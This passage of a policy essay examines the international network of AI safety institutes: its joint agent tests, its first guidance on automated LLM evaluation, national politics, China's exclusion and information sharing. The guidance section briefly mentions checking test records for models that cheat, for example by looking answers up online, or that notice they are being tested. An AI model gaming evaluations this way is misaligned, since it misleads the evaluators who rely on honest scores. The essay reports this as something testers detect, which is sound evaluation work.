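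Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), hardly helped. Model E used up its token allowance in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly by repeating itself. Ten attempts at each puzzle gave hardly more certainty than five. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected one model and not the other, but the report contradicts itself about which. Its statistical analysis found that model E got worse at higher temperatures, but its list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both name model F. Whichever model it was, the result supports the testers' advice to tune the settings for each model separately.

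The testers also found faults in the test environment. They searched the records for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout", and found signs of a fault in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's. In one puzzle, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and the report attributes four failures in ten attempts to this mistake. A keyword search cannot show that a fault caused a failure, and the affected puzzles could still be solved in other ways. Even so, the agents may have been better at hacking than their scores suggest.

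Seah and colleagues stress that they wanted to improve testing methods, not to judge models. They ran each combination of model and language in Singapore's strand only once, and with 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. They also withheld the models' names. The results can therefore help other testers, but customers and regulators cannot use them to decide whether to avoid a particular product.

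### A new name and a coordinator

In early December 2025, the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The Network kept the same ten members but dropped "safety institutes" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this role as helping to shape the members' work and doesn't mention any authority over them.

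The discussions in San Diego led to a list of eight points of agreement, which appeared in February 2026 in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for instance, that testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and state how uncertain their results are. They also listed five questions that they had not settled:

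- Should a test start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm?
- What should testers with limited money and staff do first?
- Which information should they keep secret?
- How flexible should templates for test reports be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, and not just the model inside it?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Network's American member, hosted the meeting. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including draft guidance it had recently released for public comment.

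### The first guidance document

That draft, known as NIST AI 800-2, became the main basis for the Network's first guidance document. The Network completed *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul alongside another research conference. The document is soft law in Slaughter's sense. It is meant for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses, and it covers tests that a program or another AI model grades.

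The Network advises evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure, then choose a benchmark that measures it. The benchmark should be neither too easy nor too hard, and its questions should not be in the model's training data. Evaluators should grade all models the same way, but may give them different instructions to find out the most each can do. This deals with the 2024 disagreement over reading scores.

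Evaluators should not calculate a model's final score on the same questions they used to adjust their instructions, because that would overstate the model's ability. The Network suggests dividing the questions into separate sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to explore how the model behaves, 150 to improve the instructions and the other 46 for the final result. The Network also recommends doing small trial runs, repeating attempts, keeping full records and checking AI judges against a sample of human verdicts. Evaluators should read the records for signs that a model has cheated, for example by looking up the answers online, or has noticed that it is being tested.

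The document takes its three principles for designing a test from the American draft: comparability, resemblance to real use and control of costs. It repeatedly refers readers to that draft for details. But its method of dividing up questions comes from British guidance, and some of its advice on grading comes from Singapore's.

The document does not explain how to create new tests. It also leaves out agents, red-teaming (attempts to break a model's safeguards), tests of propensity (how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do), and studies of how much AI adds to a person's abilities. The Network's first guidance therefore does not cover the subjects of the two largest exercises it had run. The Network notes that much of the advice also applies to agents, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority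 for further guidance.

Interpreting the results is also out of scope, although the members had named it in 2024 as an example of the guidance they planned to develop. Two institutes could follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release. Agreeing on interpretation would be harder, because the members would have to decide how much risk is acceptable as well as how to measure it.

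Three members published their own answers to some of the questions from February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except where details could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. The French institute advised evaluators with few resources to first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. This comes closest to the missing subject of interpretation, but it is one institute's advice, not an agreed position of the Network.

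The Network does not appear to have announced another meeting, joint exercise or member between July and early December 2026, but some members have continued to work together in pairs. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, describes the first joint technical workshop of the Japanese and South Korean institutes, which 30 people attended on 8 and 9 October. The Korean side presented its work on red-teaming models that handle more than one kind of input, such as text and images.

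## Strengths and limits of the AI network

Most detailed assessments of the Network were written around the time of its launch, before it had tested agents or produced guidance. Comparisons between its later record and the records of the banking and competition networks are therefore largely inferences from what its members have done.

### What has worked

Governments set up the Network quickly. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, and a year later ten members met in San Francisco. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, call the institutes one of the first, perhaps the first, models of AI governance that different governments have adopted in a similar form. No government had to ratify anything, an advantage Slaughter sees in networks. Members were slower to agree on substance and took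 another 20 months to complete their first guidance document.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that loose networks suit AI better than a central body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea proposed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the founders of OpenAI. They say that AI changes too fast for one institution, and that when several groups work in parallel, the failure of one does not stop the rest. They also cite Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of its size because each member can connect with every other. Ten institutes can form 45 pairs and twenty could form 190, but an institute with a small staff cannot keep up exchanges with many others.

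The joint tests are the best evidence that members work together. In these tests, members traced differences in maths scores to settings in their software, and they pooled native speakers of ten languages, whom few institutes could have found among their own staff. Smaller members plausibly gained tools and experience too, but this benefit is unmeasured. Slaughter could count the officials trained by the SEC, the American securities regulator, whereas the Network does not appear to publish similar figures.

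The Network also survived a change of government in the United States, its first chair. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, President Donald Trump rescinded the executive order behind much of the previous administration's AI policy, and the American institute's founding director soon resigned. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the $3.8 million the United States had promised for research was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled. Yet the institute kept many of its functions under a new name, and UK AISI still listed the United States as a member in July 2026. The Network's informality probably helped, because a government that loses interest can do less without publicly leaving a treaty, but it also means that nobody can hold a member to its promises.

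### American methods and regulatory export

The Network based its guidance mainly on an American draft, so the guidance may be a case of regulatory export. The US government has said it wants such influence. In June 2025 the Commerce Department tasked the renamed American institute, CAISI, with resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

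The guidance is a weaker case of regulatory export than the SEC's campaign, in which the SEC asked foreign agencies to obtain new laws. Britain and Singapore contributed some of the guidance's methods, and it advises evaluators on how to measure a model without prescribing what companies must do. For now, "export of methods" is probably more accurate. It would become regulatory export if a body with legal powers, such as the European Commission, began to judge companies by tests that followed the guidance.

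### What members can do at home

The networks Slaughter describes work because officials use the powers they already have at home. Most members of the AI network have few such powers. Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers in 2024.

| | Basel Committee | International Competition Network | AI network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 27 jurisdictions | about 130 jurisdictions | 9 countries and the EU |
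| **Typical powers at home** | Supervise banks and make them hold more capital | Investigate companies and challenge mergers | Test models and advise |
| **Main joint product** | Capital standards | Recommended practices for merger review | Test methods |

The EU's AI Office is the exception, because it belongs to the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

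The UK AI Security Institute needs companies' consent to test their models. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI, leading developers trust the institute enough to let it test models before release. The study describes this access as unmatched by any other independent body, although CAISI also tests unreleased models. Companies can withdraw their consent, and the institute cannot compel them to continue.

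The Asian institutes have an advisory role too. Singapore's institute is an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre. South Korea placed its institute inside a government-funded research organisation. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves inspections and fines to the science ministry. If these institutes find a dangerous flaw, they must persuade another part of government, or the company, to act.

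### American access before release

CAISI has no licensing power either, but it has gained access to most of the leading American developers. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic (*CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint*, 2026). The same month, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make companies submit models for review, but could offer them a voluntary route through CAISI.

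The White House had planned an executive order on such reviews, but cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, reports that Trump worried about weakening the American lead over China. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly warned him that morning that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. In June, Trump signed a revised order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* describes it as even milder than the previous draft.

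The administration's actions that month were stricter. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic. Anthropic withdrew the model and its restricted sister model, Claude Mythos 5, until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

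Think tanks with opposing politics reached similar conclusions. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) saw "a licensing system in disguise" and complained that the government had justified the export controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. The progressive Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, considered the framework voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it.

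These events show that the government with the most influence over leading developers can act without using anything the Network's members have agreed on. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls under authority separate from CAISI's testing role. A ban on foreign users could also, in principle, have cut off staff at the other members' institutes. Slaughter expected shared methods to shape how officials use their power at home, but there is no public evidence that they did so here.

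### Governments set the institutes' purpose

Both leading institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute, and the UK government said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, not on free speech. In June the American one became CAISI. CIO Dive reported that Lutnick said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." NIST (2025) announced that CAISI would remain within the agency and serve as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

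Observers disagreed about how much the American change mattered. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the fact that the institute's core mission would continue. Carvao (2025), at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Both can be right, because an institute can run the same tests for a government that wants something different from the results. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) supports this reading. It reports more attention to the potential of commercial AI alongside continued work on safety and vulnerabilities.

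The Network dropped "safety" from its own name six months later. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) gives the official explanation, a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, with an emphasis on testing methods. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the national changes also contributed.

Many central banks have legal protection from ministers, which gives some members of the Basel Committee a degree of independence that AI institutes lack. A minister can redirect an AI institute simply by announcing the change. The Network therefore fits Slaughter's broad definition of a government network better than Keohane and Nye's narrower one. In Slaughter's theory, dependence on ministers has the advantage of giving voters somebody to hold responsible, but it also means that each election could disrupt the Network's work.

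The United States reorganised its institute in June 2025 and did not take part in the exercise on agents the following month. UK AISI's account of the Network's work a year later does not explain the absence. The reorganisation, lost funding or a choice about priorities could each have caused it, but the timing alone is not enough to tell which did.

### China and others outside

China is the most important country missing from the network. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in England, it signed a declaration supporting an "internationally inclusive" research network on the safety of advanced AI. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* records that Chinese representatives attended the 2024 Seoul summit but did not sign the statement about a network of institutes. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings.

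DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists three explanations for China's absence from the network that observers had discussed privately. China's bureaucracy may have been too slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina concludes that the story "remains unclear".

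In February 2025 China presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under government ministries. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, or that it tested models itself, although several of its members did such testing. Its main purpose was to represent China abroad. At its launch, the association proposed that the United Nations be the main forum for AI governance, with safety institutes sharing best practices and governments setting early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risks.

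China called for an international AI institution within the UN framework in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and in July 2025 it renewed its call for a widely recognised safety framework, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Ideas from the AI summits have also reached China, although it is not a member of the Network. After AI companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, a Chinese industry alliance drew up its own commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Slaughter would recognise these commitments as soft law, although they came through industry and experts rather than the Network.

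India and the United Arab Emirates are also outside the network, although India announced an institute in January 2025. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) counts the UAE among the countries developing AI close to the frontier.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups that could write standards, using ratings based on Fort's judgement rather than on measurements.

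| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that endorsed the Seoul declaration | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul countries | Medium | Medium | High |
| Global membership | Low | High | Low |

The case for including China is that AI accidents and attacks can cross borders, and standards that omit a leading developer fail to address much of the risk. Kerry and colleagues, however, expect the deepest cooperation among allies, because AI matters to national security and wider groups have less common ground. American law also makes it harder to work with China. For example, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the Chinese association, is on a US trade blacklist, though Singapore has worked with it on red-teaming.

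Adan and colleagues suggest tiered membership as a compromise. Countries with established institutes would vote and see all shared material, while associate members would join working groups and see some of it. China could be an associate, or individual Chinese institutions could be observers. The proposal would also bring the Network closer to Slaughter's norm of deliberative equality, which requires clear conditions for entry. At present, an excluded country cannot tell whether it was left out for lack of competence or for political reasons.

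### What members can safely share

The argument for a small group depends on whether its members share secrets. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes would gain or lose by sharing theirs. These institutes have the most to share because leading AI companies operate in their countries. Thurnherr proposes that, before sharing any information, they ask whether it is proprietary to a company and whether a leak could help someone build more powerful systems or threaten national security.

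| Thurnherr's advice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, testing standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts of capabilities, detailed test methods, results after a model's release |
| Do not share with the whole Network by default | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

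Even test methods can be sensitive. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a tester has to get the best performance out of it, and a criminal could use the same technique. But if institutes share too little, they duplicate work, and countries may drift towards different standards. Thurnherr also warns that if everyone adopts the same methods, nobody may notice their faults.

Adan and colleagues likewise advise against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. Companies cooperate with the American and British governments partly because those governments have authority over them, which the Network lacks. Securities regulators solved a similar problem with a memorandum open only to agencies with the legal power to obtain and share records. The AI network has no equivalent, though Adan and colleagues proposed secure channels like those financial intelligence units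 use to exchange information.

Most of what the Network has published belongs in Thurnherr's lowest-risk group: test methods, lessons, and scores for models it sometimes did not name. This weakens the argument for keeping China out. If the ten members do not exchange their most sensitive findings through the Network, a Chinese associate who attended sessions on test design would learn little that was secret. The argument would be much stronger for a smaller group that did exchange such findings.

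### Three tasks, three kinds of problem

Verdier's distinction between coordination, distributive and enforcement problems helps to predict where the Network will succeed. Agreeing how to score a test is a coordination problem, because all the institutes gain from comparable results, just as competition authorities gain from using the same merger form. The Network has already made progress on this.

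Choosing a standard that suits some companies more than others is a distributive problem. Suppose members had to decide whether developers may release a powerful model for anyone to download. A strict rule would do little harm to a company that sells access through its own servers, but could destroy the business of one that gives its models away. Several leading Chinese developers and France's Mistral release models this way. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has defended open models, arguing that outsiders can spot their faults more easily, while the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has warned that they could lead to catastrophe. Technical evidence can narrow that dispute, but members would still have to decide whose companies should lose business. On Verdier's account, they would probably weaken the standard or accept the version that the most powerful government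 preferred. So far they have avoided the choice, since their guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

Holding back a dangerous model while rivals proceed requires enforcement. Trump postponed the executive order out of concern that the United States might lose its lead over China, and Britain and the EU delayed bank rules for the same kind of reason. The Basel Committee at least grades its members' rules in public. The AI network has no inspections or penalties, and it does not include China, the rival that most worries Washington.

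Even here, evidence from tests could change what governments want. Suppose the payoffs are those of the bank example, except that releasing a dangerous model also lowers the releasing country's payoff by 2, because an accident would probably hurt its own people first. If the other country held back, a country would get 2 from releasing its model and 3 from holding back. If the other country released its model, it would get −1 from releasing and 0 from holding back. Each country would do better by holding back, whatever the other did. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on governments believing the tests and expecting the harm to fall on their own countries. A shared, credible test would matter most under those conditions, and much less for a model whose main victims were likely to be abroad.

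### Agreements between two countries and among leaders

Defenders reply that networks make stronger agreements easier to reach. Thurnherr expects practical cooperation to build trust that governments could later use for more demanding tasks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the Network as an early phase in building an international system of AI safeguards, because joint testing will reveal where countries need common rules. One possible next step is for countries to accept each other's risk assessments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes this as an aim of the Network but notes that its members set no measurable targets or specific follow-up. The Basel Committee's history supports the defenders' general argument, since bank supervisors had worked together for 14 years before they agreed on capital standards.

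Two-country agreements already go further in some respects. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to build a common approach to testing, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and explore staff exchanges. Later that year they jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. Thurnherr's framework allows for this, since each institute could share with a trusted ally what it would withhold from the whole Network. The Council on Foreign Relations (2024) reported that the Network would build on the British-American framework. Britain also formed a partnership with Canada, and the American institute opened a technical dialogue with the EU's AI Office. If the most useful exchanges stay within such pairs, however, smaller members will still depend on what the larger ones choose to pass on.

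On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes China and India, and its leaders gave financial regulators new mandates after the 2008 crisis. A compact could give AI institutes new mandates too, and their shared test methods could support the independent checks. Governments would still have to decide what happens when a model fails.
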